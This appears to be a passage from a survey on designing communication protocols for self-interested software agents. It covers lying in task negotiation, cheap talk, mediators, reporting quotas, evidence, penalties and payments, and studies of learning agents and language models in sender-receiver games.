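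In a "task-oriented domain", each agent has a set of tasks that it could complete alone with a known amount of work. Two agents declare their tasks and look for a division that saves work for both. The protocol selects the deal with the highest product of the two agents' savings, which is John Nash's bargaining solution, and breaks ties at random. An agent can lie by hiding a task or by declaring one it doesn't have. An invented task is a "phantom" if the agent couldn't produce it when the deal required handing it over, and a "decoy" if the agent could create it on demand.

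In one of their examples, two delivery agents start from the same post office. Each has a letter for address A and a letter for address B, which are on different roads. A round trip costs 4 to A, 2 to B and 6 to both. Under the best division, one agent goes to A and saves 2, while the other goes to B and saves 4. The protocol chooses at random who goes where, so each agent saves 3 on average.

Now the first agent invents a letter for address C, which lies beyond B and requires a round trip of 8. The second agent won't go to C, since it could do all its own work for 6. The protocol therefore sends the second agent to A and the first to B and C. The first agent goes only to B and saves 4 for certain.

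The agent could get the same result on this map by hiding its letter for B, so that it appears to have only one letter, for A, at a cost of 4. The only division that gives both agents a declared saving sends the other agent to A and this one to B, where it also delivers the hidden letter.

Both lies fail if the protocol permits only all-or-nothing deals, in which a weighted coin decides who delivers everything. The protocol sets the odds so that both agents have the same declared saving. If the declared costs are k₁ and k₂, and delivering everything costs K, the first agent does all the work with probability

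1/2 + (k₁ − k₂)/(2K).

When both agents are honest, each has a 1/2 chance of doing all the work and saves 3 on average, as before. The invented letter raises k₁ and K to 12, so the first agent's chance rises to 3/4. Even if it skips C, its average cost is 4.5 and its saving falls to 1.5. Hiding the letter for B lowers its chance to 1/3, but whenever the other agent makes the deliveries, the first agent has to take the hidden letter to B at a cost of 2, so its average saving is 2.67.

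| What the first agent declares | Saving when deals divide the letters | Saving with all-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3 | 3 |
| Hides the letter for B | 4 | 2.67 |
| Adds a false letter for C | 4 | 1.5 |

The two protocols allow the same declarations and differ only in which deals they permit, which is enough to make honesty the better strategy for the agents.

Whether this works in general depends on how the costs of tasks combine. A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. It is concave if an extra task never adds more cost to a larger set of tasks than to a smaller set inside it. It is modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The theory also covers "mixed" deals,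 in which the tasks can be divided in any way and a weighted coin decides which agent takes which part. The next table shows which lies can benefit an agent whose partner is honest.

| Domain | Fixed division of tasks | All-or-nothing deals | Mixed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Decoy | Hidden, decoy |
| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | None | Hidden |
| Modular | Hidden | None | Hidden |

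In subadditive domains, the two kinds of coin-toss deal deter phantom tasks only if an agent caught inventing one faces a large enough penalty. The lie can be exposed because, depending on the toss, the liar may have to hand over a letter that doesn't exist.

Mixed deals include every all-or-nothing deal, so an agent that negotiates over them has more options and can again benefit from hiding tasks. A designer who makes such a protocol more flexible may therefore also give agents more reason to lie.

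Deliveries on a road network without loops form a concave domain, so an agent can't gain by lying under all-or-nothing deals. Loops can make the domain non-concave. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, an honest agent saves 1.5. If it declares a decoy letter for an address already on its own route, its declared cost stays the same, but the apparent cost of delivering everything rises from 7 to 9. The odds shift in its favor, and it saves 1.72 while the other agent's saving falls to 0.5. Even if the agent knows only that its own tasks cost more than the other's, it can construct a decoy that may increase its saving and never reduces it.

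*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the analysis to more than two agents, using a rule based on the Shapley value, which is an agent's average contribution over every order in which the agents could join. As with two agents, when deals are all-or-nothing, an agent can gain by using decoys in subadditive domains but cannot gain from any lie in concave ones.

All-or-nothing deals have practical drawbacks. One agent has to be able to do everyone's work, which is why the delivery example puts no limit on how many letters an agent can carry. An agent that dislikes risk may prefer a fixed share of the work to a coin toss between doing all of it and doing none. The deal also depends on the loser of the toss doing the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that it will, because someone outside the negotiation can enforce the deal.

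### Keeping the receiver to the rule

When a supplier reports truthfully under the cap, the buyer's agent has a reason to break the rule. Suppose b = 0.08 and the supplier reports 0.4. The rule requires an order of 0.48, but the buyer's agent now knows the capacity and would rather order 0.4. If suppliers expect this, they exaggerate, and the exchange becomes cheap talk again. Alonso and Matouschek cite a description of delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned", since an owner can always overrule the decision later.

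A buyer that deals with many suppliers may keep its word to protect its reputation. Alonso and Matouschek model a long-lived principal that meets a new agent in each period, with everyone learning the state afterwards. If the principal breaks its rule, later agents stop trusting it and play the best cheap-talk equilibrium. In the running example, a breach gains the buyer at most b², but the buyer then bears the extra loss from cheap talk in every later period. At b = 0.08, the buyer keeps to the cap if it values the next period at least 24% as much as the current one. At b = 0.25 the figure is 60%, because the gain from a breach is about ten times as large, while the extra loss per period is only about twice as large.

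*Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), the published version of this work, finds the best rule for any degree of commitment. When the bias is small, a cap is best for any smooth distribution of states. But reputation works only if later suppliers can learn what the buyer did and what the true capacity was. An agent that meets strangers through an open protocol may leave no such record.

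Software can address this more directly, because a protocol can carry out the rule in code. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argued that game theory's idea of a strategy fixed in advance suits programs better than people, because a program follows its instructions exactly. That fairly described the agents of their time. A language model that reads a report and then decides what to order is closer to the uncommitted receiver, so code outside the model has to enforce the rule.

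To implement the cap, the system has to place the order directly from the supplier's number, without letting the buyer's agent revise it. A limit on the order tool is not enough. A quantity field that accepts at most 0.92 stops the buyer's agent from ordering 0.95, but not from ordering 0.4 when the rule requires 0.48. The supplier also needs some assurance that this code is running and that the operator can't change it after reading the report, because an operator that can change it isn't committed to the rule.

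A coarser order tool can make the promise unnecessary, as it did with the orders of 0.34 and 0.66. Suppose b = 0.08 and the tool accepts only 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppliers with capacities between 0.32 and 0.52 prefer the order of 0.5 to any other. If the buyer's agent learns that capacity is in that range, it would like to order 0.42. The closest order the tool accepts is 0.5, so it places the order that the supplier wants. The other orders work the same way. The receiver's loss is 0.0085, a third of the loss in the best equilibrium with unrestricted orders, and the buyer's agent can still choose any order the tool accepts.

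The orders have to be at least 2b apart for this to work. If the bias were 0.12, the suppliers that wanted an order of 0.5 would have an average capacity of 0.38, and the buyer's agent would order 0.3 instead. Babbling also remains an equilibrium, as it does whenever the receiver is free to ignore the message.

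## The view that protocols need mediators, quotas, evidence or penalties

A protocol can change what the sender gains by exaggerating while leaving both agents free to choose. It can route reports through a mediator, limit how many favorable reports the sender can make, require evidence, or penalize overstatement. Most of the examples below use b = 0.3, a bias at which a single direct message conveys no information and the receiver's loss is 0.0833.

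### Mediators that garble reports

In 1991 the economist Roger Myerson described a game in which a player can't communicate by direct message but can by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. As Blume and colleagues recount, the player releases the pigeon in only one of two states. The other player knows the state if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise can't tell whether it got lost or was never released, and has to respond in a way that allows for both.

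A mediator, meaning a neutral third party, can create the same doubt on purpose. The supplier's agent reports privately to the mediator, which then recommends an order that the buyer's agent is free to ignore. Goltsman and colleagues found the best rule for such a mediator. At b = 0.3 it looks like this:

| Reported capacity | Chance of recommending 0.3 | Chance of recommending 0.567 |
|---|---|---|
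| Below 0.133 | 100% | 0% |
| Above 0.133 | 13% | 87% |

The buyer's agent has reason to follow both recommendations because each equals the supplier's average capacity in the cases where it is given. The agent sees 0.567 only when capacity is above 0.133, but it can see 0.3 when capacity is very low or much higher.

The supplier's agent has reason to tell the truth. A supplier with a capacity of 0.133 wants an order of 0.433, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.567. Suppliers with less capacity prefer a certain order of 0.3, and those with more prefer the chance of an order of 0.567. If the mediator passed on reports unaltered, a low report would bring an order of only 0.067. Suppliers with capacities above 0.017 would then stop making low reports, and the rest would stop too once the buyer's agent adjusted to that.

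The receiver's loss falls to 0.07, and the sender's falls from 0.173 to 0.16. Goltsman and colleagues show that no mediator can do better. If the sender knows the state and the receiver chooses its own action, the receiver's loss depends only on how a sender in the lowest state fares. Writing L₀ for the loss of a supplier with no capacity,

receiver's loss = [b(1 − b) + L₀]/3.

At b = 0.3, that supplier wants 0.3 but gets 0.5 under babbling, so L₀ is 0.04 and the formula gives 0.0833. With the mediator, the supplier gets exactly 0.3, so L₀ is 0. Since L₀ can't be negative, the formula can't give less than b(1 − b)/3, the lower limit mentioned earlier. The bound holds for biases up to 1/2, beyond which no mediator can improve on babbling.

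| Bias b | Loss with one direct message | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |

At b = 0.12 the mediator adds almost nothing, because the lowest order in the direct equilibrium is 0.13, very close to what a supplier with no capacity wants. A noisy channel with the right error rate reaches the same bound. Blume and colleagues add that if error rates vary enough from message to message, agents can get as close to the bound as they like without anyone tuning the noise.

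For biases up to 1/8, Krishna and Morgan's two-round conversation, described earlier, does as well as any mediator. Suppose the bias b is 0.08. The supplier's agent first says whether capacity is above 0.16, while both agents send random messages that together determine whether the conversation continues. If capacity is below 0.16, the buyer orders 0.08. If it is above, the conversation stops with 20% probability and the buyer orders 0.58. Otherwise the supplier's agent says whether capacity is above 0.42, and the buyer orders 0.29 or 0.71. A supplier with a capacity of 0.15 would rather get an order of 0.29 than 0.08, but the risk of an order of 0.58 deters it from overstating its capacity. The buyer's average loss is 0.0245, compared with 0.0263 when the supplier's agent sends a single message. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed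 number of rounds matches the best mediator.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about disputes that may turn violent. When the conflict is intense or the parties know very different things, a mediator improves on direct talks by passing on their reports imprecisely.

The scheme fails if the supplier's agent can also write to the buyer's agent directly. Suppose it writes, "Our capacity is above 0.133, whatever the mediator recommends." The buyer's agent would have reason to believe this, because suppliers with less capacity prefer an order of 0.3 to one of 0.567. But if it acted on such messages, the only suppliers recommended 0.3 who didn't send one would be those with capacity below 0.133. Their order would drop to 0.067, so they would start sending the same message. A protocol that offers both a mediator and a free-text channel may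 therefore get no benefit from the mediator. Even without the direct channel, the buyer does worse with the mediator than with the cap on orders described earlier, which has a loss of 0.054 at this bias.

### When both sides have something to hide

In many exchanges, each agent has private information and each takes an action. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study firms that report to a mediator, receive private recommendations and then set their own prices. A firm can both lie to the mediator and disregard its advice. Dai and Merotto assume that payoffs are quadratic, that the firms' private information is independent, and that a higher price at one firm makes higher prices more attractive to the others.

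If the private information is about production costs, the mediator can't convey any of it, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm sets a high price. Firms will follow the mediator's recommendations only if those that report high costs face higher prices from their rivals on average. But a low-cost firm gains the most from rivals' high prices because it earns more on each extra sale, so it would claim to have high costs.

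Private information about demand is different, because a firm with strong demand sets a higher price and also gains more from its rivals' high prices. The mediator can ask each firm whether its demand is below a cutoff and, when all of them say yes, sometimes reveal that they did. A firm that reports low demand then learns something useful about its rivals, but they charge lower prices on average than if it had reported high demand and learned nothing.

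This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each firm's sales fall by half a unit when it raises its own price by one and rise by a quarter of a unit when its rival raises its price by one. Dai and Merotto's condition then requires the weakest possible demand to be less than a fifth of the average. If it is higher, even the weakest firm has too much to gain by claiming strong demand.

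The firms benefit whenever such a mediator works, but their customers may not. Dai and Merotto's examples include RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Regulators have long worried about such intermediaries.

### An AI mediator with information of its own

In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026), two regional managers adjust their plans and lose if the plans diverge. Each manager privately knows whether local conditions call for an increase or a decrease, and whether their own preference is for a strong or a moderate response. An assistant has a forecast, which the managers lack, of how large the adjustment should be. It forwards the managers' reports unchanged, so the firm's only choice is how much of the forecast to release before they report.

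In the numerical example, coordination has a weight of 0.2 in each manager's loss. If the forecast is 1.2, a moderate manager wants an adjustment of 0.2 and a strong one wants 2.2. The moderate manager knows that a colleague will move only part of the way toward whatever target it reports, so it would ideally report six times its true target, which is 1.2. But it can claim only 0.2 or 2.2, and 1.2 is halfway between them, so it is just willing to tell the truth. If the forecast is 1.3, the two targets are 0.3 and 2.3, and the moderate manager would ideally report 1.8. It now does better by exaggerating, because 1.8 is closer to 2.3 than to 0.3.

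A precise forecast can therefore make the managers less candid. If forecasts are spread evenly from 1.01 to 1.35, the firm does best when the assistant reveals the exact forecast only if it falls outside a middle range of about 1.10 to 1.30. Otherwise, the assistant says only that the forecast is in that range, and the managers plan for 1.2 and report their preferences honestly. This policy limits what the senders know, as in the earlier example of a sales agent that sees only a band of capacities, whereas Goltsman and colleagues' mediator limits what the receiver learns.

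Candor can hurt the firm, because managers who know each other's preferences also accommodate them. Once the coordination weight is above about 0.41, this accommodation harms the firm more than better prediction helps it, so the firm prefers to release the full forecast and hear only about local conditions. At lower weights, the firm's preferred policy can leave both managers worse off than talking directly without the assistant. If the managers must agree to use the assistant, the firm may have to blur the forecast more.

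Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human intermediary with the same information and ability to commit could do all this. They also assume that the managers settle on the reporting pattern the firm prefers when several are possible, so the results are a best case for the firm.

### Quotas on favorable reports

Suppose an agent submits ten tasks to a shared service and labels each one "urgent" or "routine". Fast handling is worth 3 to the agent for an urgent task and 1 for a routine one, and slow handling is worth nothing. If the agent can use the labels freely, it labels every task urgent.

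Now suppose the service knows that exactly five of the ten tasks are urgent and accepts only lists with five "urgent" labels. Honest labels earn the agent 15. As with the earlier rule that accepted only reports listing two spare days, each false claim has to replace a true one, so the agent gains 1 and loses 3. The agent would still like fast handling for all ten tasks, but under the quota it can only indicate which tasks matter more, and its interests don't conflict with the service's on that.

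A quota can remove the bias from the running example altogether. Suppose the supplier makes ten goods, each on its own production line with its own independent capacity, and wants every order to be b too high. The buyer's agent asks only for a ranking of the goods by capacity. It then orders 1/11 of the good at the bottom, 2/11 of the next, and so on up to 10/11. No ranking changes the total order, so the supplier can't use one to get larger orders overall. It can only choose which good gets which order, and its loss is lowest when the largest orders go to the largest capacities. The orders also equal the average capacity at each rank, so the buyer's agent wants to place them and needs no commitment. With K goods,

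receiver's loss per good = 1/(6(K + 1)).

The loss per good from ranking is 0.0152 with ten goods and 0.0017 with a hundred, however large the bias b is. With ten goods, ranking does worse than a separate message about each good when the bias is small. At b = 0.04, separate messages have a loss of 0.0132 per good. The accuracy of the ranking also depends on the supplier being equally biased about every good. If the bias is 0.3 for one good and 0.1 for another, the supplier ranks the first above the second even when capacity for the first is up to 0.2 lower.

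Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general theorem about quotas. Several agents face many independent copies of the same decision. Each agent must report every possible preference as often as it is expected to occur, and the protocol then applies its usual rule to each decision as if the reports were true. As the number of copies grows, the share of false reports goes to zero in at least one equilibrium, and the agents' average payoffs in every equilibrium approach what they would get if everyone told the truth. The most that a colluding group can gain also goes to zero. The protocol needs no payments.

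The theorem requires the rule to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one agent better off on average without hurting another. When an agent swaps two of its own reports, the other agents still see the same mix of reports. If the swap made the agent better off, a rule with the swap built in would help that agent without hurting the others, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

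One of their examples is a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. If both are free to walk away, no arrangement for a single trade gets them to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. If they instead decide on many trades at once, and each must report each of five possible valuations in exactly a fifth of them, the share of wrong decisions goes to zero as the number of trades grows. The later paper *A note on linked bargaining* shows that a slightly richer set of reports makes the losses shrink exponentially with the number of trades instead of polynomially.

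In practice, the service may know only how often urgent tasks occur. If each of ten tasks has an independent 50% chance of being urgent, exactly five are urgent only about a quarter of the time. When seven are urgent, a quota of five forces even an honest agent to label two of them routine. A quota of half the tasks forces an average of 1.2 false labels out of 10, 4 out of 100 and 13 out of 1,000.

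With more than two labels, an agent may tell more lies than the quota requires. Suppose a quota allows one "urgent", one "normal" and one "low" label, and an agent has two urgent tasks and one normal task. It could comply with one lie, calling an urgent task "low". But if a long delay to an urgent task would be very harmful, it prefers to tell two lies, calling that task "normal" and the normal task "low". In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) used an example of this form to correct the original theorem. With m possible labels, the number of lies can be up to m − 1 times the minimum. The share of lies still goes to zero, so the main conclusion holds.

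### Quotas over time

An agent that reports on ten tasks in a single list must know about all of them when it reports. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies a sender that sees a new state each period and reports on it before the next one arrives.

In a version of their example, a supplier's capacity is low or high each day with equal probability, and the buyer places a small or a large order. The supplier gets 2 from any large order. A small order gives it 1.5 when capacity is low and 1 when capacity is high. The buyer gets 2 from a large order on a high day, 1 from a small order on a low day, and nothing otherwise. If there is only one day, the supplier says "high" whatever its capacity, so the buyer ignores the message, places a large order and gets 1 on average.

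If the two deal every day, the buyer's agent can divide time into long blocks and count the reports. It follows the reports until either "low" or "high" has filled half the block, then places the order that matches the other report for the remaining days. The supplier gets the same number of large orders whatever it reports, and it does best when the small orders fall on low days. The supplier's average payoff is about 1.75 and the buyer's is about 1.5.

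The supplier would do better under babbling, which gives it 2, but it can't cause babbling on its own. If it says "high" every day, the buyer's agent soon stops listening and places small orders for the rest of the block. The buyer's agent also keeps to the scheme, because if it didn't, the supplier's agent would never send an informative message again and the buyer's payoff would fall to 1. Repetition therefore replaces the outside enforcement that a one-time quota may need.

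This works only if both sides are patient. In the shortest version, the buyer acts on the first day's report and places the opposite order on the second day. The supplier is then honest only if it values a payoff tomorrow at more than two-thirds of the same payoff today.

Renault and colleagues prove that near-truthful reporting is possible for patient players if two conditions hold. Telling the truth must be the sender's best option among all ways of reporting that use each message as often as the corresponding state occurs, and the receiver must do better than it would by ignoring the messages. The states can be correlated over time, as long as today's state eventually stops being useful for predicting later ones.

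Both kinds of quota require an accurate estimate of how often each state occurs. If the service sets the quota at 50% urgent when the true share is 80%, an honest agent has to mislabel three tasks in ten, no matter how many it submits. A fixed quota over a single batch has a similar problem when an outage makes every task urgent at once, because it limits truthful reports of urgency as well as exaggerated ones.

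### Evidence and unravelling

In cheap talk, every sender can use every message. If some messages require evidence, the messages a sender can use depend on the true state. Suppose the supplier's agent can attach a signed inventory record that shows its exact capacity, or attach nothing, but can't forge a record. With b = 0.3, every supplier will reveal its capacity, by the following argument, known as unravelling.

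1. If the buyer's agent treated a missing record as no news, it would order 0.5. Every supplier with a capacity above 0.5 would attach its record to get a larger order.
2. A missing record would then mean a capacity between 0 and 0.5, so the buyer's agent would order 0.25. Suppliers with capacities between 0.25 and 0.5 would now attach their records too.
3. The order for a missing record would fall to 0.125, then 0.0625, halving each time. In the end, only a supplier with no capacity has nothing to gain from a record.

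The receiver's loss falls to zero, and the supplier's falls from 0.173 to 0.09. The argument works for any positive bias b. The steps differ when b is small, because some suppliers with little capacity then attach records to avoid an order too large even for them.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes how the argument extends to partial evidence, such as proof that capacity is between 0.3 and 0.6. The buyer's agent should assume the least favorable value the evidence allows, here 0.3, and order that amount. A supplier with more capacity than that then prefers to prove its exact capacity.

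Unravelling depends on this skepticism. If the buyer's agent still orders 0.5 when it sees no record, every supplier below 0.5 stays silent and the buyer's agent has a loss of 0.042. A form with an optional evidence field could lead to the same outcome if the agent reading it treats an empty field as neutral.

Each supplier must also be able to prove its capacity. If a quarter of suppliers have no record and can't show that they have none, a skeptical buyer's agent can no longer treat silence as proof of low capacity. In equilibrium, it orders 1/3 when it sees no record, and suppliers with capacity below 1/3 withhold their records to pass as suppliers without one. The buyer's agent's loss is 0.037, of which at least 0.021 is unavoidable given the missing records.

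Costs also stop the process. If suppliers must pay 0.07 to produce a record, those with capacities below 0.2 don't produce one. This does little harm, since the buyer's agent still learns that their capacity is low.

### When the best protocol relies on a lie

Evidence can also rule out some lies but not others. In 1986 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont asked when a designer in this situation can restrict attention to protocols in which everyone tells the truth. Their answer was the nested range condition, which requires that if sender A can pass for sender B, and B can pass for sender C, then A can also pass for C.

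The condition holds when a supplier can hide stock but can't invent it. A supplier with 30 units can pass for one with 20, a supplier with 20 can pass for one with 10, and the supplier with 30 can also pass for one with 10. When the condition holds, any outcome that some protocol achieves can also be achieved with truthful reports.

A protocol that relies on truthful reports can do worse than one that allows some exaggeration when an audit catches only large lies. Suppose capacity is low, medium or high, and a supplier can overstate it by one level without being caught, but not by two. Every supplier wants a large order. The designer wants large orders to go to medium and high suppliers and small orders to go to low ones. A protocol that relies on truthful reports would have to give a large order to anyone who reports "medium", and low suppliers would then report "medium". The designer should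 instead give large orders only to those who report "high". Medium suppliers will then report "high" and get a large order, while low suppliers would be caught if they did the same.

| True capacity | Reports it can make | Best report under the second protocol | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium | Either | Small |
| Medium | Medium, high | High | Large |
| High | High | High | Large |

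Every order matches what the designer wanted, but only because medium suppliers misreport. Requiring truthful reports would give the designer a worse result.

### Penalties and inflated language

Kartik treats cheap talk and hard evidence as two ends of a scale, running from no penalty for lying to a prohibitive one. In between, the penalty grows with the size of the lie. It might come from random audits, the effort of falsifying data or a dislike of lying. When his model is applied to the running example, a supplier with capacity ω that claims r incurs a penalty of k(r − ω)². If an auditor checks one report in ten and fines the supplier ten times the squared error, k is 1.

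The penalty does not make the supplier honest. Suppose the buyer's agent can work out the true capacity from the claim and orders that amount. The order is still b too low for the supplier, so it gains by making a slightly larger claim as long as the extra penalty is small enough. The buyer's agent expects this and discounts the claim. The overstatement settles at

r − ω = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kr/b)).

With b = 0.3 and k = 1, a supplier with a capacity of 0.4 claims 0.67, and the buyer's agent correctly infers 0.4. If the supplier claimed 0.4, the buyer's agent would infer 0.18. Almost every supplier lies and is penalized for it, but the lies don't deceive the buyer.

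Claims can't go above 1, so suppliers near the top all claim 1, and the buyer's agent can't tell them apart. A larger penalty makes this group smaller, but no penalty of this kind eliminates it. The table applies Kartik's formulas with b = 0.3, and the sender's loss includes its penalties.

| Penalty rate k | Capacities the buyer can identify | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.0833 | 0.173 |
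| 0.05 | None | 0.0833 | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | Below 0.20 | 0.0427 | 0.184 |
| 1 | Below 0.60 | 0.0054 | 0.151 |
| 4 | Below 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |

The buyer learns something from the supplier's message only if the penalty rate k is above b − 1/4, which is 0.05 here. At 0.05, every supplier claims the maximum and incurs the penalty, and the buyer learns nothing. At 0.25, the buyer is better off than without communication but the supplier is worse off, so the supplier would not choose to join the protocol. At 1 and above, both are better off than without communication.

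A fee for sending a message works differently from a penalty for a false one, because honest senders pay it too. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that may fight because each fears that the other is hostile. A member of one group can pay to send a reassuring message. The message persuades nobody if the fee is so low that hostile groups also send it, and nobody sends it if the fee is too high. Even with a fee between these limits, if messages sometimes leak, one publicly known failure of reassurance can lead later members to distrust every such message and fight indefinitely, while one known success can make peace last.

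### Prices and payments

If the agents can pay each other, a price on the order can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the supplier pays 2b for each unit ordered, in the same terms as its losses. For an order a, its total loss is

(a − ω − b)² + 2ba = (a − ω)² + 2bω + b².

Only the first term depends on the order, and it is the buyer's own loss. The supplier therefore ranks orders the same way the buyer does and has no reason to misreport in any format. At b = 0.3 the price is 0.6 per unit, and the buyer can return the average payment as a fixed sum so that the supplier doesn't lose overall. If the designer thinks the bias is 0.2 when it is really 0.3, and so sets the price at 0.4, the supplier behaves as if it had a bias of 0.1.

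With the right penalty, a larger vocabulary reduces the receiver's loss in a way it doesn't under cheap talk. With N labels covering equal ranges, the loss is 1/(12N²), which is 0.0208 for two labels, 0.0052 for four and 0.0013 for eight.

Liad Blumrosen and Michal Feldman proved a much more general version of this result in 2013. They studied mechanisms with payments in which each participant has a single private number but can choose from only a few reports. For a broad class of goals, the best mechanism with m permitted reports falls short of the best unrestricted one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/m² or faster. The restriction doesn't create a new incentive problem either, because the designer can set payments so that each participant does best by using the reports as intended, whatever the others do. A designer who can set payments therefore loses little by offering a short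 menu, and most of the benefit comes from the first few options.

Penalties work only if someone discovers the truth, and setting this price requires knowing the bias. Another kind of payment depends on how one agent's report compares with another's. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) designs such payments for reports with two possible values, such as whether a product was good or bad. Honest reporting has to pay more than lying by a margin that the designer chooses, which should exceed whatever an agent could earn elsewhere by lying.

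Suppose two buyers' agents have each dealt with the same supplier. An agent that had a good experience believes there is a 0.8 probability that the other did too, while an agent that had a bad experience believes there is a 0.4 probability that the other had a good one. The protocol pays each agent 2 if both report "good", 3 if both report "bad", and nothing if they disagree. If the other agent reports honestly, the expected payments are as follows.

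| Own experience | Payment for reporting "good" | Payment for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Bad | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Telling the truth yields a payoff exactly 1 higher than lying in both cases, so a supplier would have to offer more than 1 to get a false "good". The protocol works without verifying what really happened.

The weakness is that honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. It earns each agent about 1.67 on average, but each gets 2 if both always report "good" and 3 if both always report "bad". Agents that can coordinate, or that learn from their payments over many rounds, may drift toward one of these patterns, and the protocol would then pay more for reports that carry no information.

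## Do AI agents report as equilibrium theory predicts?

A form with two labels split at 0.34 suits a supplier with a bias of 0.08 only if the supplier's agent chooses between the labels as equilibrium theory predicts. If agents report differently, a form fitted to the equilibrium may discard information they would have given. Three studies have put AI agents into Crawford and Sobel's game, with different results. Two simple learning programs that adapt to each other settle on equilibrium play. A learning sender that faces a much quicker receiver never settles, and it reveals more than it would in any equilibrium. Language models mostly add their bias to the true state and report the total.

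### Two learners that settle on an equilibrium

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a sender and a receiver that both learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates. An entry in the sender's table is the payoff it expects from sending a particular message in a particular state, and an entry in the receiver's table is the payoff it expects from a particular action after a particular message. After each round, a program moves the entry it has just used slightly toward the payoff it received:

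new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff.

With α = 0.1, an estimate of −0.04 followed by a payoff of −0.01 becomes −0.037. The programs mostly choose options with high estimates, but they also experiment, less often as time goes on. They don't remember individual rounds, because Condorelli and Furlan wanted to represent a large population of agents that meet anonymously.

In the baseline version, capacity takes one of six values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2. The supplier chooses one of six messages, and the buyer chooses one of eleven orders, in steps of 0.1. Condorelli and Furlan tried 101 biases between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs for each.

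The gaps between capacities change the equilibria a little. If the buyer's agent believes exact reports, a supplier that overstates its capacity must do so by at least 0.2, so exact reporting is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1. Communication ends at a bias of 0.3 instead of 1/4, because a supplier with no capacity then wants an order of 0.3, halfway between the 0 it gets by admitting this and 0.6, the average of the other five capacities. The same reasoning, applied to the remaining cases, gives the best equilibrium for each range of biases.

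| Bias b | Capacities that share a message in the best equilibrium | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All | 0.117 |

Each of the learners' messages nearly always came to cover an unbroken range of capacities, as in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. The messages became less informative as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the second-best, which becomes best at a higher bias. Below 0.1 they did less well. They reported exactly only when the bias was close to zero, and by about 0.05 they had already dropped to the equilibrium that is best just above 0.1. Learners that experimented for longer came closer to the best equilibrium.

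Changing the number of messages had the effects the synonym argument predicts. With nine messages instead of six, the sender learned to leave the spare ones unused, and the outcome was much the same, although learning took longer. With three, the learners tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. Changing the number of orders to 9 or 21 made little difference.

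When low capacities were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than it would have under babbling, while the sender did better. This doesn't fit equilibrium theory, in which a receiver never does worse than under babbling because it can always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect it has to do with cases where several orders are equally good for the receiver. Learning by trial and error therefore doesn't guarantee that a receiver does at least as well as it would under babbling.

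### A learner that never settles

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) kept the learning sender but replaced the receiver. The new receiver always knows how the sender currently behaves, including how often it experiments, and responds to each message by ordering the average capacity behind it. It resembles a customer who works out how a recommendation system behaves faster than the system changes. It doesn't try to train the sender by punishing bad reports.

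There are 21 capacities, in steps of 0.05, and 21 messages. As the sender learns, its choices become very sensitive to its payoff estimates. By the end, it is about 22,000 times as likely to choose a message as one with an estimated payoff 0.001 lower, but it still picks about one message in a thousand at random.

Calvano and colleagues began with the case where b = 0. Babbling is an equilibrium even then, but the learner always escapes from it. Suppose the sender happens to send one message slightly more often when capacity is 0.8. The buyer's agent then orders slightly more after that message, which helps when capacity is 0.8 and hurts when it is 0.1. The sender therefore uses the message more at 0.8 and less at 0.1, and the message gradually acquires a meaning.

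The learner can provably settle only on equilibria that reveal a lot. Each message must cover an unbroken range of capacities, the number of capacities in neighboring ranges can differ by at most one, and the middle capacity, 0.5, must have its own messages. The last condition holds because a message that the sender uses only in experiments gives the buyer's agent no information, so the agent orders 0.5 when it sees one. A supplier with a capacity of 0.5 can therefore always get the right order by sending such a message.

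With 21 capacities, in the least informative outcome that satisfies these conditions, the sender reveals 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 exactly and groups the rest into ranges of two, three and four on either side. The receiver's loss is then 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, which is 98% of the possible gain from communication. All 1,000 runs that started from babbling achieved at least that share, and the median was 98.6%. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the grid becomes finer.

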